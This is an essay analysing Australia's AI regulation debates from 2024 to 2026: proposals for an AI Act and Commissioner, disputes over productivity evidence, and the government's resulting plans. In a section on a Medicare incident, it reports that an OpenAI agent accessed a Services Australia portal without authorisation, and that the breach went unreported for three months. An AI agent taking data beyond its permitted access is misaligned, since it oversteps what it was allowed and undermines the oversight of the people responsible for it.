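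In Europe, OpenAI would therefore have to bring an old model into compliance by a fixed date, but a private employer could keep using old screening software as long as the vendor didn't change it much. This gives the vendor a reason not to fix bad software. A fixed deadline for both would be simpler and would better address Per Capita's concern. The government could give companies more time to reconstruct old records, which may no longer exist, than to run new tests.

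### The debate over an AI Act

Like Per Capita, the consumer group CHOICE wanted an AI Act and a standalone AI Commissioner, whose powers would include making rules and using criminal and civil penalties. But CHOICE wanted principles, rather than a list, to determine which systems were high-risk. The communications consumer body ACCAN stressed in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) that the regulator would need enough resources to enforce the law. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the academics Angus, Bailo and colleagues agreed with the government that current laws and enforcement systems were not fit for purpose.

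The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Guardrails for High-risk AI* (2024) argued for an AI Act on different grounds. Because Australia has no national human rights act, the Commission wanted the definition of high-risk AI to refer expressly to domestic and international human rights law. In 2021 it had called for an AI Safety Commissioner, mainly to advise government and help existing regulators build expertise, which is a more modest role than Per Capita and CHOICE wanted.

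The main opposing argument was that AI is the wrong thing to regulate. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), an American think tank, warned against "myopic AI-focused regulations" that ignore similar risks from other sources. It wanted the government to set goals for each sector before imposing guardrails. The argument has some merit, because a simple keyword filter or a prejudiced manager could reject the same women as the hospital's software, and an AI Act would do nothing about either.

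However, the prejudiced manager works at one hospital, while hundreds of employers might use the same model and repeat its mistake. That scale is a good reason to test the model before release, even if the law against discrimination should be the same for everyone. The government had also partly justified the guardrails by pointing to low public trust in AI. The Center replied that extra rules do not necessarily increase trust once a baseline exists, and it expected people to trust AI more as they used it. But hiring software is tested to avoid rejecting people unfairly, which would be worthwhile even if trust did not change.

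The Menzies Research Centre, a think tank associated with the Liberal Party, objected to making developers address every foreseeable use by their clients. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it compared this to banning fast cars because drivers might speed. The analogy does not work very well, because governments allow fast cars and still require manufacturers to fit brakes. The objection is stronger if it concerns cost, because OpenAI can probably afford to consider hundreds of possible uses, but a small Australian developer might not.

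The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, also made a submission. According to the ADM+S Centre, the Commission favoured relying on existing laws, an approach the Centre's researchers disagreed with. The Commission developed its case more fully in 2025, when the debate moved from safety to productivity.

New AI laws can work alongside existing ones. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Human Technology Institute called for reform that built on current laws and clarified who was legally accountable, but took no position on the overall mix of legislation. ACCAN supported an AI Act as a baseline, with extra rules for particular sectors where necessary. Even the government's version of an AI Act would have left much of the work to existing regulators. The main disagreement was about whether anyone should have power over a developer like OpenAI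 before its model causes harm, which amending the hospital's obligations does not provide.

### The Senate inquiry and automated government decisions

A Senate committee was examining AI at the same time. Its chapter on regulation, the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, includes a warning from publishers that generative AI can present false information with great confidence. For the hospital's applicants, a summary could report an employment gap that never existed.

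The committee made 13 recommendations in November 2024. It recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the whole economy, in line with the government's third option. The law would define high-risk AI by principles, supplemented by a non-exhaustive list of known high-risk uses that would expressly include general-purpose models. This is better than using either principles or a list alone, because the vendor of the hospital's software would know whether its product counted as high-risk, and a new kind of harmful product could still be regulated even if nobody had foreseen it. However, listing all general-purpose models would impose duties on some harmless ones.

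Other recommendations covered AI that affects people's rights at work, payment for and transparency about copyrighted training material, and automated decisions by government. The government did not introduce the recommended law and later dropped the mandatory guardrails.

CHOICE, ACCAN and others had asked for much the same thing as Per Capita, so the committee's support for an AI Act does not show that Per Capita influenced it. The September proposals show no sign of direct influence either. Their main text cites 2023 submissions by the Australian Human Rights Commission and Women with Disabilities Australia, but not Guiao's.

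Per Capita returned to the subject in February 2025 with its *Submission on the use of Automated Decision-Making by Government*. The consultation, described in the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, considered a consistent framework for automated decisions in government services. It followed the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to demand money unlawfully from welfare recipients. Per Capita addressed how much agencies should disclose about their systems and whether riskier decisions should carry stronger safeguards. Robodebt did serious harm without a general-purpose or even a sophisticated model, which supports the Center for Data Innovation's point that a law confined to AI would miss some of the worst cases.

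## The 2025 dispute over productivity and what the government decided

By the middle of 2025, the government had not decided whether to write the guardrails into law, and the debate had shifted to economic growth. Australian productivity was growing slowly, and AI looked like a possible remedy. On 5 August, the Productivity Commission estimated in its interim report *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) that AI would probably add more than A$116 billion to economic activity over the next decade.

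The Commission wanted the government to look for gaps that AI had exposed in existing regulation and, where possible, fill them by amending that regulation. It saw AI-specific rules as a last resort and wanted the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails in the meantime. Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide rules for AI "could see Australia fall behind the curve".

A$116 billion is about 4.3% of Australia's annual output of roughly A$2.7 trillion. If the estimate means that annual output will be that much higher after ten years, and people work the same hours, then labour productivity (output per hour worked) will also be 4.3% higher. That would be a welcome but modest gain of about 0.4% a year. Some forecasts are lower and others higher. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) reports that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor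 productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.53% over ten years. The economist Philippe Aghion expects AI to add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth every year.

The Commission's A$116 billion figure is also an estimate of how much AI will add to the economy. King's warning depends on an estimate of how much an AI Act would reduce that gain, which the figure does not measure. If an Act delayed some products and cost Australia a twentieth of the gain, for example, the loss would be A$5.8 billion, and the government would have to weigh that against the harm the Act prevented.

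### Per Capita's reply

Two weeks later, Per Capita published a literature review, *Checking for MistAIkes, the hidden negative externalities in the AI productivity debate* (2025). A negative externality is a cost that falls on somebody other than the person who causes it. Per Capita complained that many claims about productivity came from short experiments in controlled conditions, or from technology companies pursuing their own interests. It looked instead for studies of real workplaces by independent institutions that took harms into account, and drew four themes from them:

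- productivity gains are uneven and unclear, and will probably take many years to arrive;
- AI often adds to people's workload or creates new tasks;
- workers face cognitive decline, extra pressure and fewer opportunities for the young, which could reduce productivity later;
- worker displacement, unclear liability, and breaches of privacy and copyright remain unresolved.

Guiao described some of the studies in an opinion piece of 3 September, *AI is the not silver bullet to a sluggish economy* (2025). Experienced programmers needed extra time to review AI's output and correct its mistakes. Teachers found that AI did not really understand their curriculum and marked students too generously. A Danish study followed 11 occupations for two years and found that AI hardly made a difference. Another found "cognitive debt" in people who relied on AI too much, which affected how they learned, retrieved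 information and managed tasks.

Guiao also cites research by Atlassian, an Australian software company that has invested heavily in AI. Atlassian found that inefficient organisations lost some of the early benefits, and that managers expected far more from AI than workers experienced. Per Capita generally distrusts company research, but a company has little reason to invent disappointing results about a technology it is promoting.

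These studies show that AI can fail to save time, but they can't show how often. Per Capita was looking for counterpoints to optimistic claims, so the studies it found are probably not typical. They are also dated, since a two-year study that had finished by September 2025 must have started by 2023, when chatbots were much worse than they are now.

One of Guiao's examples, the "AI efficiency trap", could even be evidence that AI raises productivity. In it, employers treat the expected gains from AI as the new standard, and workers have to produce more to keep up. That may be unfair to the workers, but if they do produce more, productivity has risen.

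### Newer evidence on productivity

AI has improved greatly since mid-2025, so a programmer who spent hours correcting its code then would probably need less time now. The question is whether better models have made whole businesses more productive.

The best recent evidence against large gains is a survey that the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, published in February 2026. According to Hazan, it covered about 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported no change in productivity over the previous three years, even though the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and early 2026.

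Firms that did not use AI can account for only part of this result. If 29 in every hundred firms had no AI and all of them reported no change, at least 51 of the other 71, or about seven in ten firms using AI, must have reported the same. But the survey measured productivity by sales per employee, which might not rise when staff answer emails faster. It also covered the period since early 2023, most of which came before the best current models.

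Experiments on particular tasks have found much larger gains. Hazan puts the usual range at 14% to 40%, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support staff at a large software firm and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14% on average. Novices and less skilled staff improved by 35%, while the most experienced gained little or nothing. The staff were doing their ordinary jobs, so the study is hard to dismiss as a laboratory exercise, although it does fit Per Capita's claim that the gains are uneven.

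In another experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did tasks, some with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and some without it. On tasks that suited the model, consultants using it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On tasks beyond its abilities, they were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer. Current models can do far more of those tasks, but consultants still have to know when not to trust them.

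The software company Workday found in 2026 that reviewing and correcting AI's output took up 37% to 40% of the time AI seemed to save. This supports Per Capita's claim about extra work, but it also means workers kept roughly 60% of the saving.

There is weak evidence of productivity gains across the whole American economy. Hazan reports that software and AI-related capital accounted for about half of the growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, and the figure includes ordinary software.

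Gains on individual tasks may not show up across a whole firm at first, because a business may have to retrain its staff and redesign their work before it benefits much from a new technology. Factories had electric motors in the 1880s, but large productivity gains did not appear until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories to suit the motors. Guiao makes a similar comparison with steam, electricity and the internet. Guiao seems to have been right that the gains would take time, but the experiments make it much harder to argue that they are imaginary.

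### Do uncertain gains justify an AI Act?

The opinion piece ends by calling for a national AI Act and an AI Commissioner. Per Capita was a little more flexible in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission’s Five pillars of productivity inquiry* (2025), released on 26 September, which asked for a commissioner "or central governance body". It also asked for research into the downsides of AI and for the inquiry to take account of workers' wellbeing and Australians' intellectual property.

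Uncertain gains weaken the argument for haste, because if AI takes decades to improve productivity, Australia would lose little by spending an extra year or two on good rules. But this does not show that existing laws fail. Slow adoption would also give Parliament more time to amend those laws one by one, as the Commission recommended. The case for a new regulator would arguably be stronger if AI transformed the economy quickly, because existing regulators might not keep up.

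Existing laws also carry large penalties. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Australia* says that a company can face a penalty of A$50 million or more for a serious or repeated breach of privacy. Since March 2026, the maximum for many breaches of consumer and competition law has been at least A$100 million. The privacy regulator has already applied the Privacy Act to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that scraped people's photographs from the internet. Guiao's objection to guidelines without penalties therefore doesn't apply to the Commission's position, because the Commission was defending laws that carry penalties.

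To support an AI Act, Guiao needed to show harms that these laws could not address. The review's reference to unclear liability is relevant, and so is the difficulty a rejected job applicant would have in finding out what went wrong inside a model. Evidence that teachers save less time than expected is a reason for schools to buy carefully, but it is not relevant to the case for an Act.

The Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, answered the Commission more directly. It accepted that ordinary regulatory principles could work for some kinds of AI. But it argued that advanced AI was different because nobody knows how its capabilities will develop, it has a huge range of uses and scientists poorly understand how it works. Regulators who wait for gaps to appear are therefore likely to miss something. The institute proposed a national scientific body to measure AI's capabilities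 and risks and help develop new rules. This body would be less powerful than Guiao's commissioner, but it would give a future regulator the expertise to judge a company's safety tests.

### The government rejects a standalone Act

The government sided mostly with the Commission. In early December 2025 it released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). In the foreword, the government promised technology that "works for people, not the other way around". The plan relied on existing laws, with targeted changes where those laws could not deal with a proven risk. The government said it would not proceed with the mandatory guardrails for the time being.

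The Commission issued its final report on 10 December. According to DLA Piper, the report kept AI-specific regulation as a last resort, to be used only if existing frameworks cannot be adapted sufficiently and technology-neutral rules are unworkable or inadequate. This test is demanding, but some AI-specific law could pass it. Discrimination law applies whether a person or a program rejects a job applicant, but it is harder to write a useful technology-neutral rule for testing a model with abilities its developer did not expect.

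New guidance from the National AI Centre replaced the voluntary safety standard at about the same time. The guidance, published in October, recommends six practices, such as deciding who is accountable and maintaining human control. It was the third set of voluntary principles since 2019, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

The government also created an AI Safety Institute to evaluate new capabilities and share information about risks, which is fairly close to what the Gradient Institute wanted. By July 2026, the Safety Institute had started testing the most advanced models, according to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The Safety Institute has no enforcement powers, so if it found a dangerous flaw in a model, it would have to persuade the developer or a regulator to act.

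### The Office of AI and rules for data centres

On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Albanese announced mandatory national standards and set up the Office of AI in his own department. The Office gives the government a central place to coordinate AI policy, which Guiao had wanted, but it advises and designs laws rather than enforcing them. According to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*, Albanese did not want to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment.

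The most detailed standards concerned data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), operators would have to put as much power into the grid as they use and meet energy and water efficiency requirements. Computer Weekly reports that they would also pay their full share of grid connection costs.

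These rules address one of the problems on Guiao's list, the environmental impact of data centres. They would not help someone whose loan application a program wrongly rejected. The public consultation, which ran from 18 September to 9 October, had the same emphasis. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* lists topics such as energy, water, workforce skills and where to build.

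The government was dealing with other harms separately. Its consumer safety priorities included a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to design safe products and anticipate harm. It also planned changes to privacy and consumer law, work on AI in the workplace and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. Four ministers shared these five projects, and each had relevant experience, but the public would lack the single place to complain that an AI Commissioner would offer.

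In *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI* (Matulionyte, 2026), a law academic described the July approach as softer than hard regulation such as the guardrails. She also thought Albanese had exaggerated when he said Australia would be the first country to bring AI issues into a single national framework, since the EU had passed its AI Act in 2024. But she noted that the EU had since weakened some requirements and postponed deadlines, so Australia was not unusual in avoiding strict rules.

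### The Medicare incident

The government became much more willing to regulate developers after it learned about an incident at Services Australia, the agency that delivers Medicare. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, took information from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal without authorisation. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that OpenAI emailed the notification to a generic public inbox.

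The portal was a public-facing statistics service and the information has since become public, so the incident matters more for what it revealed about the law. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Criminal law often depends on intent, and OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional. The government also had not set up a dedicated system for reporting AI incidents. Such a system might have shortened the three-month delay.

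The possible gaps identified in existing law are better evidence for Guiao's position than anything in the productivity dispute, but they do not prove that Australia needs a single AI Act. Parliament could fill one gap by changing criminal law and another by requiring companies to report incidents.

The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not release the findings, so outsiders cannot judge how well the recommendations fit what happened. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting within a set time and develop options for a "failure to prevent" offence. This offence would presumably punish a company that did not take proper steps to stop its AI from causing harm, even if nobody there intended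 it. This would partly answer Guiao's earlier question about who is responsible.

Accepting the recommendations did not change the law. The review created no reporting duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

### The proposed regulator and Guiao's AI Commissioner

On the same day, Albanese announced an AI safety regulator to enforce standards for frontier AI, which government documents define as the most advanced current models. Besides the testing, security and reporting duties described earlier, developers would have to identify and reduce serious risks from their models, and adapt as the standards changed. According to So, the government has established the regulator, but ABC News reports that it is still only planned.

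The regulator differs from the AI Commissioner that Guiao and Per Capita proposed in several ways:

| | AI Commissioner | Proposed AI safety regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A standalone Australian AI Act | AI standards legislation, due in early 2027 |
| Who it would cover | Developers and deployers across the economy | Developers of frontier models operating in Australia |
| What it would cover | Activities on a list of high-risk uses, including AI already on sale | Security, serious risks and incidents involving frontier models |
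| Workers and creators | Part of the case for a central body | Mainly left to other laws and ministers |
| Penalties | No detailed scheme | Heavy financial penalties, with amounts undecided |
| Status in December 2026 | Not adopted | Announced but not yet operating |

In the earlier example of the hospital's hiring software, the proposed regulator could require an independent assessment of OpenAI's model and penalise OpenAI for ignoring a serious risk. The regulator would probably have no power over the hospital or the company that sold it the software, unless that company also developed frontier models. The AI Commissioner could deal with OpenAI, the hospital and the software company.

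Under the narrower plan, a small expert staff could examine each developer of frontier models closely because there are few of them, while a commissioner for the whole economy might spend most of their time on routine complaints. A small business using AI to draft emails would face no new rules. But the regulator would miss harmful programs that, like Robodebt, use older or simpler technology.

The plan does concede an important point to supporters of an AI Act. In 2024, they wanted someone to have power over developers before a model caused harm, and the government now intends to create that power for the most capable models. Guiao's arguments about productivity probably did not change the government's mind, since the announcement followed a specific security failure and the new duties respond closely to it.

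Parliament could later widen the AI regulator's powers, perhaps to cover high-risk uses in hiring or lending. The eSafety Commissioner's role has grown in a similar way. Australia appointed the commissioner in 2015, and since December 2025 the office has also enforced the ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

Australia may also find it difficult to control companies that do most of their work overseas. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain and attracted the computing used for training. Her claim is probably too strong, since Australia could fine a company for selling an unsafe model in the country wherever it was trained. But an inspector could more easily examine a model in Sydney than one in California. Arabia called existing copyright licensing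 arrangements the main barrier to training in Australia, so her proposal for strengthening the regulator could conflict with Guiao's demand that AI companies pay creators.
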